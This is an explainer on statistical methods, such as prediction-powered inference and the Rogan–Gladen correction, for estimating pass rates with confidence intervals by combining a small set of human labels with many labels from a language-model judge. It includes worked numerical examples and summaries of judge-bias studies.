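# Statistical guarantees from combining a few human labels with many model-judge labels

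## Why combine a few human labels with many from a model judge?

A model judge is a language model that grades the output of another AI system. It receives either an answer and a rubric or two answers to compare, and returns a verdict. Evaluators use model judges because human graders are slow and must be paid. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) put the cost of one comparison at about $0.001 to $0.015 with 2025 models, or about $10 to $150 for ten thousand.

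Some of a model judge's verdicts are wrong, and the errors often go in the same direction, so an average over ten thousand verdicts can be very precise but wrong. People can usually check only a few hundred. Statisticians have developed two families of methods that combine the human and model labels to give results with a stated level of confidence. One estimates an average, such as a failure rate or a win rate, and the other identifies individual verdicts that an evaluator can rely on.

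In one study of legal research, a model judge gave far more labels than humans did. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 413 questions of US law, each with a rubric of about nine pass-or-fail criteria. The model judge gave all of the roughly 50,000 verdicts. To check the judge, three attorneys graded 341 criteria from 45 answers to 15 questions.

The human label, Y, is the verdict that the method treats as the truth, whether it comes from one person or a majority of annotators. The judge label, f, is the model's verdict on the same item. The n items with both labels form the calibration set, and another N items have only a judge label. The target data are the items the evaluator wants to make a claim about. Each label is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and θ is the share of the target data that people would pass. This share is unknown because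 people have not graded every item.

### Bias, variance and the confidence interval

An estimate of θ can be wrong because the sample was unrepresentative by chance or because the grader makes systematic errors. Variance measures how widely estimates would spread across many fresh samples. Bias is how far the average of those estimates is from θ. Sampling more items reduces the variance but not the bias.

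A 95% confidence interval is a range that comes from a procedure which captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. How often a procedure really does so is its interval coverage, and a procedure that claims 95% can fall far short. For n human labels with a pass share of Ȳ, the usual interval is

Ȳ ± 1.96 √( Ȳ(1 − Ȳ) / n ).

The attorneys marked 67.7% of their 341 criteria as passed, which gives an interval of about ±5 points. The interval narrows only with the square root of the number of labels, so reaching ±1 point would take some 8,400 labels.

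The formula assumes an independent random sample, meaning that every item in the target data has the same chance of selection and that one item's selection or label carries no information about another's. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) says that, in a calibration set, whether an item gets a human label must not depend on what that label would be or on the judge's verdict. If people label only the suspicious-looking answers, their labels won't represent the rest of the data. In the legal data, criteria that belong to the same answer probably tend to pass or fail together, so 341 criteria from 15 questions hold less information than 341 unrelated ones, and ±5 points is optimistic.

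Human labels from a random sample give an unbiased estimate with high variance, while the judge provides so many labels that the estimate from them has almost no variance but an unknown bias.

### What the judge reports on its own

Two numbers describe a judge that gives pass-or-fail verdicts. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the probability that it passes an item that people pass. Its specificity, q₀, is the probability that it fails an item that people fail. The judge's passes then come from two places: a share θ of the items deserve a pass and get one with probability q₁, and the remaining 1 − θ deserve a fail but slip through with probability 1 − q₀. On average the judge alone reports

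θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) = θ(q₀ + q₁ − 1) + (1 − q₀).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula to show which way the error runs. Subtract θ and what remains is (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) − θ(1 − q₁), the wrongful passes minus the wrongful fails. When few items deserve a pass there are many chances for a wrongful one, so the judge overstates a low θ. When most items deserve a pass it understates. The two errors cancel at exactly one value,

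θ = (1 − q₀) / (2 − q₀ − q₁),

which is 0.75 in their example of a judge with q₀ = 0.7 and q₁ = 0.9.

Drozdov and colleagues tried three judges on the legal benchmark. The percentages they published for one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, imply that it passed 198 of the 231 criteria that the attorneys passed and failed 100 of the 110 that they failed. So q₁ is 0.857 and q₀ is 0.909. With θ at 0.677, the formula gives 0.677 × 0.766 + 0.091, or 0.610. This matches the judge's actual pass rate of 61.0%, which is almost seven points below the attorneys'.

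Suppose 0.677 is the true rate over a very large pool of criteria and the judge keeps these error rates. The table shows the interval an evaluator would typically report and how often such an interval would contain 0.677.

| Labels | Typical 95% interval | Interval coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 341 human labels | 0.628 to 0.727 | about 95% |
| 100 judge labels | 0.514 to 0.706 | about 72% |
| 1,000 judge labels | 0.580 to 0.640 | about 1% |
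| 10,000 judge labels | 0.600 to 0.620 | practically 0% |
| 50,000 judge labels | 0.606 to 0.614 | practically 0% |

With a hundred judge labels, the confidence interval includes the true value most of the time, but only because it is wide. Adding more labels narrows it around 0.610 rather than the true value. The interval formula accounts for sample size but not bias, so readers can't detect the bias from the interval's width.

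The same thing happens in practice. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade the reasoning of two small models on biology questions, with an answer key in place of human labels. The judge alone estimated Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy at 0.826, with an interval from 0.795 to 0.857, but the true accuracy was 0.718. It estimated Gemma 3 12B's accuracy at 0.699, when the true value was 0.766, so it also ranked the two models in the wrong order. In the calibration set, the judge had passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma's. Some of the error may come from the study's design, since the judge saw only the reasoning and a model can reach the right letter by bad reasoning. Even so, a reader would have had no reason to doubt the two intervals.

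Chen and colleagues ran a similar check against people. They took comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and three rival models from Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two answers, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same pairs. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the judge-only 90% intervals contained the human win rate practically never for three of the six combinations of judge and rival, and almost always for GPT-5.2 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results are this extreme partly because every split reuses nine tenths of the same few hundred comparisons, so the judge's average and its interval hardly change from one split to the next. Using simulations with fresh data in every run, *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) shows that intervals from a ranking model that treats all judges as equally reliable contain the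 true values less often as the number of comparisons grows.

### How far judges were off in 2026

Evaluators usually justify using a model judge by citing its agreement rate, which is a poor guide to bias. All three judges in the legal study matched the attorney majority on 86.5% to 87.4% of the criteria, while pairs of attorneys matched each other on 83.4%. This comparison slightly favors the judges, because the majority view of three attorneys is more stable than one attorney's view. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each passed about 61% of the criteria, while the attorneys passed 67.7%. Of Gemini's 43 errors, 33 were wrongful fails and 10 were wrongful passes. If the criteria were independent and errors were equally likely in either direction, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times. The criteria are not fully independent, so the evidence is somewhat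 weaker, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys exactly as often as Gemini did, and its errors split 24 to 19. Drozdov and colleagues chose it as the benchmark's judge partly for this balance. But under the formula, the balance holds only near the pass rate at which they measured it. GPT-5.4's errors cancel when the true pass rate θ is about 0.62. If a model's answers truly met 85% of the criteria, the same error rates would produce a reported score of 79%, and a real gap of 15 points between two models would shrink to 11.

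Error rates measured on one task are also a poor guide to error rates on another. GPT-5.4 was also the judge in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), where it was much too lenient, with a false positive rate of 0.43. If "false positive rate" has its usual meaning there, q₀ was about 0.57, compared with 0.83 on the legal criteria. Adding one sentence that asked for conservative judgments modestly improved its agreement with people.

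The prompt can distort a judge's labels as much as the task can. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, kept 200 answers to questions about videos fixed and changed only the worked examples in the judge's prompt. The judge was LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. When three of the four examples ended in acceptance, it accepted 86.0% of the answers, compared with 56.5% in the human reference labels. Two annotators supplied those labels, and another language model broke the tie on 30 answers. Only one set of examples had this skew, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Single examples that ended in acceptance also raised the judge's scores, but by less.

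In a favourable case, *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports that a GPT-5.6 Sol judge agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of answers from four frontier models and scored all four 0.9 to 2.0 points too high. An evaluator might accept errors that small, but could not have known their size without the human labels.

Part of the judges' bias comes from features unrelated to quality. Soumik showed judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown formatting (headings, bullets, bold type) and one in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares eight judges and finds that the order of the answers also matters. Swapping the two answers changed 32% of the weakest judge's verdicts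 and 14.7% of those from MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges.

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) use "bias" only for influences of this kind, of which they list twelve, and call mistakes from missing knowledge or poor reasoning "judgment errors". The distinction helps someone who wants to train a better judge, but it matters less for someone estimating an average. If a judge ignores formatting, length and order but accepts wrong answers more often than it rejects right ones, its average is still too high, and therefore biased in the statistical sense.

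### The average and the single verdict

With balanced examples in its prompt, the judge used by Ahmad and colleagues accepted 55.5% of the answers, compared with 56.5% for the reference. This is an excellent estimate of the average, but 82 of the 200 verdicts were wrong. The estimate was close because the 40 wrongful acceptances happened to nearly cancel out the 42 wrongful rejections.

Stronger judges show the same pattern on a smaller scale. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write programs that scan code for flaws, used Claude Opus 5 to grade 600 items that three annotators had also labelled. The judge gave 334 positive verdicts and the human majority gave 332. They disagreed on 44 items, but the disagreements nearly cancelled out, with 23 in one direction and 21 in the other. Someone estimating the overall rate could therefore use the judge labels almost unchanged.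 But the judge is still wrong on about one item in fourteen, which matters to someone who has to act on a particular item, say by closing a warning about a security flaw.

Estimating the average over all items and deciding whether to rely on a single verdict require different guarantees. For the average, the guarantee is a confidence interval that contains the true value at the stated rate, at least with enough human labels. Prediction-powered inference, the best-known method, subtracts the judge's mean error on the calibration set from its average over the other items. The interval can be valid even when the judge is bad, but it will then be little more precise than one based on the human labels alone. It doesn't show whether any one item was graded correctly.

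For single verdicts, the guarantee limits how often people would disagree with the verdicts that the evaluator accepts. The evaluator first sets a risk tolerance, α, such as 5%, and then uses the calibration set to choose an acceptance threshold, τ, so that people would contradict at most a share α of the accepted verdicts. The evaluator accepts a verdict only where the judge's confidence exceeds τ, and the remaining items go to a person or get no verdict. An unlucky calibration set can still produce a threshold that breaks the limit, and the error level, δ, caps the chance of that. The limit applies to the accepted verdicts as a group, so at α = 5%, one in twenty may be wrong, with nothing to show which one. Claude Opus 5 disagreed with the human majority on 7.3% of the 600 CheckerBench items, so it could not have decided all of them under that tolerance.

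## How does prediction-powered inference correct a biased judge?

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's average by subtracting the judge's mean error on the calibration set. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* and tested it in fields such as astronomy and genomics, where a machine-learning model predicts what a scientist would otherwise have to measure. A model judge similarly predicts the label a human would give.

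Write Ȳ for the average human label on the n calibration items, f̄(n) for the average judge label on those same items, and f̄(N) for the average judge label on the other N. The PPI estimate of θ is

f̄(N) − [ f̄(n) − Ȳ ].

The term in brackets is the judge's mean error. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the legal benchmark, it was −6.7 points, so PPI would add 6.7 points to the pass rate calculated from Gemini's labels on further criteria.

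The proof that this estimate is unbiased takes three lines. Let μ be the average label the judge would give over the whole population of items, which may be far from θ. Over repeated samples, f̄(N) averages μ, f̄(n) also averages μ, and Ȳ averages θ. So the PPI estimate averages

μ − (μ − θ) = θ.

The argument does not depend on the judge's accuracy. If a judge marked every answer as failing, f̄(N) and f̄(n) would both be 0, and PPI would return Ȳ, the human average.

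### The variance and the interval

A bad judge can still make the estimate imprecise. The two parts of the estimate come from separate items, so they are independent and their variances add up to

Var(f)/N + Var(f − Y)/n.

The 95% interval is the estimate ± 1.96 times the square root of this sum. More judge labels shrink the first term, but only more human labels shrink the second, which is the uncertainty about the judge's bias and is missing from an interval computed from judge labels alone.

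An estimate from human labels alone has variance Var(Y)/n. PPI improves on that when Var(f − Y)/n is smaller than Var(Y)/n by more than the added term, Var(f)/N. The judge's errors increase Var(f − Y) only if they differ from item to item. If a judge scored every essay exactly one point too high, f − Y would not vary at all.

With a good predictor, the gain can be large. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated the share of galaxies with spiral arms, taking volunteers' labels as the truth and a computer-vision model's output as f. To show that the share exceeded 0.2, PPI needed 189 labelled images, compared with 449 for the ordinary method. The interval computed from the model's predictions alone did not contain the true share.

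### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a chatbot fails, and a label of 1 means a failure. People grade n = 200 randomly chosen answers, and the judge grades those and N = 2,000 others. The human and judge labels on the 200 answers compare as follows.

| | Judge: failure | Judge: no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: failure | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| People: no failure | 22 | 138 | 160 |
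| Total | 56 | 144 | 200 |

On the other 2,000 answers the judge marks 600 failures, or 30%.

The human labels alone give 40/200 = 0.200, with a margin of 1.96 √(0.16/200) = 0.0554. The judge labels alone give 0.300 ± 0.020, an interval entirely above the human one.

For PPI, the judge's mean error is (22 − 6)/200 = 0.08, so the estimate is 0.300 − 0.080 = 0.220. The difference f − Y is +1 on 22 items, −1 on 6 and 0 on the other 172, which makes its variance 28/200 − 0.08² = 0.1336. The variance of the judge labels on the 2,000 items is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The margin is then

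1.96 √( 0.1336/200 + 0.21/2,000 ) = 0.0545.

So the evaluator has paid for 2,200 judge labels and narrowed the interval by less than 2%.

The reason is that subtracting f brings in the judge's own noise. The variance of the difference is

Var(f − Y) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2 Cov(Y, f),

where the covariance, Cov(Y, f), measures how far the two labels rise and fall together. It is the share of items that both mark as failures minus the product of the two failure rates, or 34/200 − 0.20 × 0.28 = 0.114. With these numbers the formula reads 0.16 + 0.2016 − 0.228 = 0.1336. Agreement between judge and people saves 0.228, but the judge's noise costs 0.2016, and the noise in the other 2,000 labels takes most of what is left.

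A rearrangement of the PPI estimate makes the problem easier to see:

Ȳ + [ f̄(N) − f̄(n) ].

The judge marked failures in 28% of the calibration items and 30% of the others. PPI therefore raises the human estimate by the full two percentage points, which treats each extra failure mark from the judge as an extra failure. But in the calibration set, people confirmed only 34 of the judge's 56 failure marks (61%) and found failures in 6 of the 144 answers the judge passed (4%). The difference between these rates means that each extra failure mark from the judge corresponds to only about 0.57 extra failures marked by people.

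### PPI++ and the tuning weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, scale the judge's contribution down by a tuning weight, λ:

Ȳ + λ [ f̄(N) − f̄(n) ].

A weight of 0 gives the human average and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI. Both averages in the bracket have the same expected value, μ, so the bracket averages zero and the estimate stays unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. Its variance is

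Var(Y − λf)/n + λ² Var(f)/N,

which is a parabola in λ with its lowest point at

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [ (1 + n/N) Var(f) ].

In the example this is 0.114 / (1.1 × 0.2016), or 0.514. The estimate becomes 0.200 + 0.514 × 0.02 = 0.210. Since Var(Y − 0.514f) is 0.0961, the margin is

1.96 √( 0.0961/200 + 0.514² × 0.21/2,000 ) = 0.0442.

The last column of the table gives the number of human labels that would reach the same precision with no judge.

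| Method | λ | Estimate | 95% margin | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0.200 | ±0.0554 | 200 |
| PPI | 1 | 0.220 | ±0.0545 | 207 |
| PPI++ | 0.51 | 0.210 | ±0.0442 | 315 |

A parabola is symmetric, so a weight of 1 gives about the same precision as a weight of 0.03, which is as far below the minimum as 1 is above it. Plain PPI is therefore almost the same in precision as using human labels alone. In general, plain PPI beats human labels alone only when the best λ is above one half.

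Plain PPI works better with Gemini's verdicts on the legal criteria. If Gemini graded a very large pool of further criteria, the best λ would be about 0.70. The margin from 341 human labels would fall from 5.0 points to 3.7 with PPI and 3.4 with PPI++. The calculation treats the criteria as independent, so all three margins are somewhat too small.

With a perfect judge, the best λ is N/(n + N), or 0.91 in the example, and the estimate is the plain average of all 2,200 labels. With a judge that flips a coin, the best λ is zero, so the estimate uses only the human labels, whereas plain PPI would widen the margin to about ±0.091. If a judge always gave the opposite of the human label, the best λ would be negative and the judge would be as useful as a perfect one.

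Angelopoulos and colleagues checked this behaviour in *PPI++* by simulating predictions as the true label plus noise. PPI++ matched plain PPI when the noise was small and matched the human-only method when it was large. In between, when the noise was as large as the variation in the labels, PPI++ clearly beat both. The chatbot example falls in this middle range.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate λ from the data. The formula in *PPI++* pools the variance of f over all n + N items, which gives λ = 0.50 in the example and the same interval to three decimals. When λ is estimated from the calibration labels, the proof of unbiasedness holds only approximately. *PPI++* shows that this effect vanishes in large samples, where the tuned estimate is as precise as one with the best λ and never less precise than one from human labels alone. But *No Free Lunch* (2025) notes that analyses of such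 estimators are often asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as samples grow ever larger, and a small calibration set can produce a poor λ.

### What the interval assumes

The proof assumed that f̄(n) and f̄(N) have the same expected value, which holds if the calibration items are drawn at random from the same population as the other N. If people graded the chatbot's answers from March and the other 2,000 are from June, the judge's mean error might differ between the two months, and the formula would not show it.

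The judge must also not have learned from the calibration labels. If an engineer pasted all 200 graded answers into the judge's prompt, the judge could copy the human labels. Then f − Y would be zero on every calibration item, and PPI would give 0.300 ± 0.020, the same interval as the uncorrected judge. PPI's statistical guarantee would not hold for that interval.

Milder versions of this mistake are easy to make with language models. An evaluator might draw the prompt's worked examples from the calibration set, reword the rubric until the judge agrees with those 200 labels, or use the same labels to choose between judges. If Drozdov and colleagues corrected GPT-5.4 with the same 341 criteria they used to choose it, its mean error would probably look slightly smaller than it is. The effect should be minor with three candidates, but larger for an engineer who tries fifty prompts.

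The factor of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which describes averages well only when samples are large enough. For PPI, the quality of this approximation depends on the number of judge errors in the calibration set as well as on n. If the judge made no errors on 200 items, the estimated variance of f − Y would be zero, and the interval would again be the one computed from the judge's labels alone. Yet a judge with a 1.5% error rate makes no errors on 200 items about one time in twenty. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give intervals that do not rely on the normal approximation.

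### When the judge has to learn from the same labels

Sometimes the evaluator has no good judge and needs the human labels to train one. The simple solution is to split the labels, for example by training on 100 and computing the correction from the other 100. This is valid but wasteful, because the judge is trained on only half the labels and the correction uses only the other half.

Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, use every label for both jobs. Their method, cross-prediction, works as follows with 200 labels:

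1. Divide the labelled items at random into K equal parts, or folds. With K = 10, each fold has 20 items.
2. Train ten judges, each on the 180 items outside one fold.
3. Have each judge grade the 20 items it has not seen, and average the errors over all 200.
4. Have all ten judges grade the N other items, average their labels, and subtract the mean error from step 3.

No judge grades an item it was trained on, so each judge's expected label is the same on its held-out fold as on the N items. The unbiasedness proof therefore applies to each judge separately, and so to their average.

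The interval is harder to justify, because the ten judges share most of their training data and their errors are not independent. Zrnic and Candès assume that training is stable, meaning that as the sample grows, each trained judge approaches the average of the judges that the same procedure would produce from many fresh samples. This average judge doesn't have to be accurate. They acknowledge that stability is hard to verify for complex models, and they support the method's practical use with experiments in which the intervals contained the true value often enough. They estimate the variance by retraining the model on many random subsamples of the labels (30 in their simulations).

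One of these experiments used satellite images and a limited number of field labels to estimate how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015. With 319, 638 or 957 labels, cross-prediction gave narrower intervals than either data splitting or the field labels alone, and the intervals changed less from one random split to the next. The comparison is fairer than the one in the original PPI experiments. There, PPI needed 21 field labels to show that any deforestation had occurred, while the ordinary method needed 35, but PPI's count left out the labels used to fine-tune the predictor.

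For a language-model judge, cross-prediction with ten folds requires fine-tuning ten judges and grading all N items ten times. An evaluator who uses an off-the-shelf model and chooses the prompt beforehand does not need cross-prediction.

### Where the method comes from

The arithmetic of PPI is much older than its name. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) traces it to double sampling, developed by Neyman, Cochran and Bose between 1938 and 1943, in which an investigator measures something cheap on a large sample and the costly outcome on a small part of it. Survey statisticians later called the PPI formula for a mean the difference estimator, as *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) notes. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) matches PPI++ to the generalized regression estimator, which dates from the 1970s.

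In computer simulation, this method is called a control variate. Researchers use it to estimate the average of Y when they know the exact average of a related quantity Z. If Z's average is too high in their sample, Y's probably is too, so they lower their estimate by λ times the excess. *FAB-PPI* (Cortinovis and Caron, 2025) shows that the best λ reduces the variance by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between Y and Z. PPI estimates the judge's average from N items instead of knowing it exactly, which accounts for the factor 1 + n/N. In the chatbot example, ρ is 0.63, so even unlimited judge labels would cut the variance by only 40% and leave a margin of ±0.043.

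Statisticians who study missing data also derive the formula by treating the human labels on the N items as missing, filling them in with predictions, and correcting the result using the items that people labeled. Angelopoulos and colleagues show in *PPI++* that, for a mean, the resulting augmented inverse propensity weighted (AIPW) estimator is PPI++ with λ fixed at 1/(1 + n/N). That weight is best if f is a well-calibrated probability, so that, for example, people find failures in 30% of the items the judge scores 0.3. The judge in the example gives only 0 or 1 and is often wrong when it gives 1, so the AIPW weight of 0.91 is too high and would give a margin of ±0.051. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) connects the two traditions by showing that AIPW and several survey estimators are all control-variate estimators with particular constants.

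The idea had also reached language evaluation before PPI. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) used control variates to combine human scores with the automatic metrics of the time, which mostly measured similarity to a reference text. The method saved few human labels because the automatic scores were too weakly related to human judgment. On one task, changing to a better metric raised the data efficiency from 1.03 to 1.16, where 1 means no saving in human labels. The equivalent figure for PPI++ in the chatbot example is about 1.57.

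Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of a mean is the difference estimator. They added a general method that accepts any predictor from outside the study, makes no assumptions about how it works, and covers many quantities besides means. They also published software. *PPI++* claims that survey methods handle only simple quantities and do not use machine learning. The claim about machine learning is too strong, since Breidt and Opsomer had reviewed survey estimation with modern prediction techniques in 2017. Survey researchers have since adopted PPI, and *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) combines it with survey weights.

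### Quantiles and regression coefficients

Many questions about AI systems concern something other than an average, such as the median quality score or whether longer answers fail more often.

To estimate a median, PPI takes each candidate value t and computes the share of the N judge scores at or below t. It then corrects this share using the calibration set, by adding the share of human scores at or below t and subtracting the share of judge scores at or below t in that set. If t is the true median, the corrected share should be close to one half. The confidence interval consists of every t whose corrected share is close enough to one half, given the sampling error. Other quantiles work the same way with a different target share. The basic version assumes that scores have no ties, so a five-point rating scale needs an adjustment.

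Suppose an evaluator regresses failure on answer length, and the judge is harsher on long answers than people are. Using the judge's labels alone would then overstate the effect of length on failure. The correction for a mean, the average of f − Y, would not remove this bias, because the judge might also be too lenient on short answers and have no error on average. PPI instead averages X(f − Y), where X is the answer's length, to correct the coefficient for errors that rise or fall with length.

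A median and a regression coefficient are each the value that minimises some average loss, and at that value the average slope of the loss is zero. PPI computes the slope from the judge labels, corrects it using the calibration set, and keeps the values at which the corrected slope could be zero. For some regressions, the original method had to search a grid of candidate values, which becomes impractical with more than two or three coefficients. *PPI++* replaced the search with a single estimate and a margin around it.

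In two other original tests, PPI saved a smaller share of the labels than it did for the galaxies. PPI needed 764 labels to show that the median expression level of a set of yeast genes was above a given value, while the ordinary method needed 900. For a regression coefficient linking income to private health insurance, the figures were 5,569 and 6,653.

### The Bayesian version

*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) treats the judge's average and its mean error as unknowns with probability distributions. The method starts from a weak prior, a distribution that assumes little in advance, and updates it with the data. It then draws 10,000 pairs of values from the updated distributions and combines each pair into an estimate of θ. The middle 95% of these estimates is the credible interval.

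For the plain PPI formula this produces practically the same interval as before. The advantage is that a researcher can change the formula without deriving a new variance. For judges that answer yes or no, Hofer and colleagues propose a "chain rule" estimate. It multiplies the human failure rate among the items that the judge marks as failures by the share of such items in the N, and does the same for the rest. In the chatbot example this is

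(34/56) × 0.30 + (6/144) × 0.70 = 0.211.

The result is so close to PPI++'s because the chain-rule estimate is algebraically the same as PPI++ with λ = 34/56 − 6/144, or about 0.57. This is the value calculated earlier for one judge failure mark.

Hofer and colleagues found the same in experiments on ten question-answering systems, with 300 human labels for each system and Gemini Pro, a model of the GPT-4 era, as the judge. The average width of the 95% interval was 0.105 with human labels alone, 0.095 with PPI, 0.085 with the chain rule and 0.083 with PPI++. For side-by-side comparisons, they used 59 pairs of systems that could be told apart with the full set of human labels. With only 100 human labels, the ordinary test separated 54% of the pairs and the chain rule separated 76%. The chain rule also works with a judge that sometimes answers "unknown", by treating that answer as a third category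 with its own human-labelled failure rate.

When the judge gives a numerical score, PPI can be applied separately to groups of items with similar scores. This helps if the judge is too harsh at one end of its scale and too lenient at the other. Five groups of equal size worked well. But using the calibration labels both to draw the group boundaries and to choose the number of groups is another, less obvious way of fitting on the calibration set. When a program did this, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 86% to 92% of the time.

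A credible interval describes what the evaluator should believe given the prior and the data. Cortinovis and Caron point out that it is not guaranteed to cover the true value at the stated rate over repeated samples. Their own method also uses a prior, but it guarantees coverage in large samples whatever the prior, so a mistaken prior can widen the interval without undermining its coverage. The evaluator states in advance that the judge's mean error is probably near zero. If the data support this, the interval is narrower than PPI's on average, and if the error turns out to be large, the method reverts to standard PPI.

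Priors are riskier when they come from the AI model itself. *Supercharging Bayesian Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors* (2026) used a model's predictions as prior information. When the prior was uncorrected and strongly influenced the result, the intervals almost never contained the true value. Using labelled data to correct the prior for the model's errors restored coverage to the stated level.

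## Is it better to model the judge's error rates?

PPI subtracts the judge's mean error without separating wrongful passes from wrongful fails. An older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, estimates the two kinds of error separately. The share of people who test positive differs from the share who have the disease, but epidemiologists can calculate the second from the first if they know the test's sensitivity and specificity. In 2025, Lee and colleagues proposed applying this correction to model judges.

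For a single average and a random sample of human labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than PPI, and often less precise than the human labels alone. But modelling the judge's errors can be as precise as PPI++ if you fit the same model in a different way.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimate

On average, a judge with sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀ reports a rate of θ(q₀ + q₁ − 1) + (1 − q₀). Solving for θ gives the estimate:

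(judge rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the chatbot example, a label of 1 means a failure. The judge marked 34 of the 40 failures that people found as failures, so q₁ is 0.85, and it marked 138 of the 160 good answers as good, so q₀ is 0.8625. It marked 30% of the other 2,000 answers as failures. The estimated failure rate is (0.30 + 0.8625 − 1)/0.7125, or 0.228.

The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the human labels. As the true failure rate rises from 0 to 1, the judge's expected rate rises only from 1 − q₀ to q₁, a distance of J. Dividing by J undoes this compression but also magnifies every sampling error. An error of one point in the judge's rate becomes 1.4 points in the estimate when J is 0.71, and ten points when J is 0.1.

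The variance therefore has J² in the denominator:

[ p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/n₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/n₁ ] / J².

Here p is the judge's rate, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of calibration items that people labelled 1 and 0. The three terms in the bracket come from the uncertainty in p, q₀ and q₁, in that order. More judge labels shrink only the first term. For the chatbot, the 95% margin is about ±0.073, compared with ±0.055 for the 200 human labels alone, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge's labels.

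The next table shows how quickly this gets worse, assuming 200 human labels, unlimited judge labels, a true rate of one half and a judge that is equally good at recognising passes and fails. Human labels alone would give ±0.069 in every row.

| q₀ = q₁ | J | PPI++ | PPI | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | ±0.030 | ±0.031 | ±0.034 |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | ±0.055 | ±0.062 | ±0.092 |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | ±0.064 | ±0.076 | ±0.159 |
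| 0.60 | 0.2 | ±0.068 | ±0.088 | ±0.339 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | ±0.069 | ±0.093 | ±0.689 |

In the last row, the Rogan–Gladen interval is wider than the whole range from 0 to 1. Small calibration sets make the problem worse, because the evaluator divides by an estimate of J that can be close to zero by chance. Chen and colleagues give the example of 20 human labels, about three of them positive. The typical error in q₁ is then about 0.3.

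The intervals are wide but valid. Lee and colleagues use a version that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which helps in small samples. They simulated 10,000 evaluations at each of 21 true rates, with 200 human labels and 1,000 judge labels, and the intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena win rates for six older models, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, with GPT-4.1-mini as judge. The 95% intervals contained the human win rate in 95% to 99% of 100 random splits.

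Lee and colleagues also worked out when their estimate beats one from the same number of human labels and no judge. With unlimited judge labels, the condition amounts to ρ² > ½, where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge labels. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity meets this condition most easily when the true rate is one half, and even then it must be right more than 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker ones. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

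### The best correction for yes-or-no labels

An evaluator with a random sample of human labels can combine them with the judge's labels. Chen and colleagues find the lowest variance that an estimator using both can reach if its bias vanishes in large samples.

The estimator that reaches it replaces the judge label f with E[Y | f], the expected human label given that judge label. For yes-or-no labels, this is almost the chain-rule estimate from the Bayesian version of PPI. In the chatbot example, a failure mark again counts as 0.607 of a failure and a clearance as 0.042. The average covers all 2,200 answers instead of only the 2,000 without human labels, so the result is 0.210 rather than 0.211.

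In general, the evaluator also adds the average difference between the human labels and these expected values on the calibration set. Here that difference is zero because the expected values are the calibration averages.

PPI++ also gave 0.210. When f takes only two values, any function of f is a straight line, because a line can pass through any two points, so tuning λ finds the best possible correction. The line here has a slope of 0.607 − 0.042, or 0.57, and the best λ is that slope divided by 1 + n/N. Plain PPI fixes the slope at 1, which is right only for a perfect judge.

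Maximum likelihood gives the same result by modelling the judge's errors. It finds the values of θ, q₀ and q₁ that make all the observed counts most probable, including the judge's marks on the 2,000 unchecked answers. Two yes-or-no labels have four possible combinations, whose probabilities add up to 1, so these three parameters describe them completely and the model adds no assumption about the judge. For the chatbot, the estimates are θ = 0.210, q₁ = 0.861 and q₀ = 0.852.

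These error rates differ slightly from the raw ones because maximum likelihood corrects a flaw in Rogan–Gladen, which uses the 200 human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. Maximum likelihood also uses the fact that people found failures in 20% of a random sample. That 20%, the judge's 30% and the raw error rates are not quite consistent, so maximum likelihood adjusts all three.

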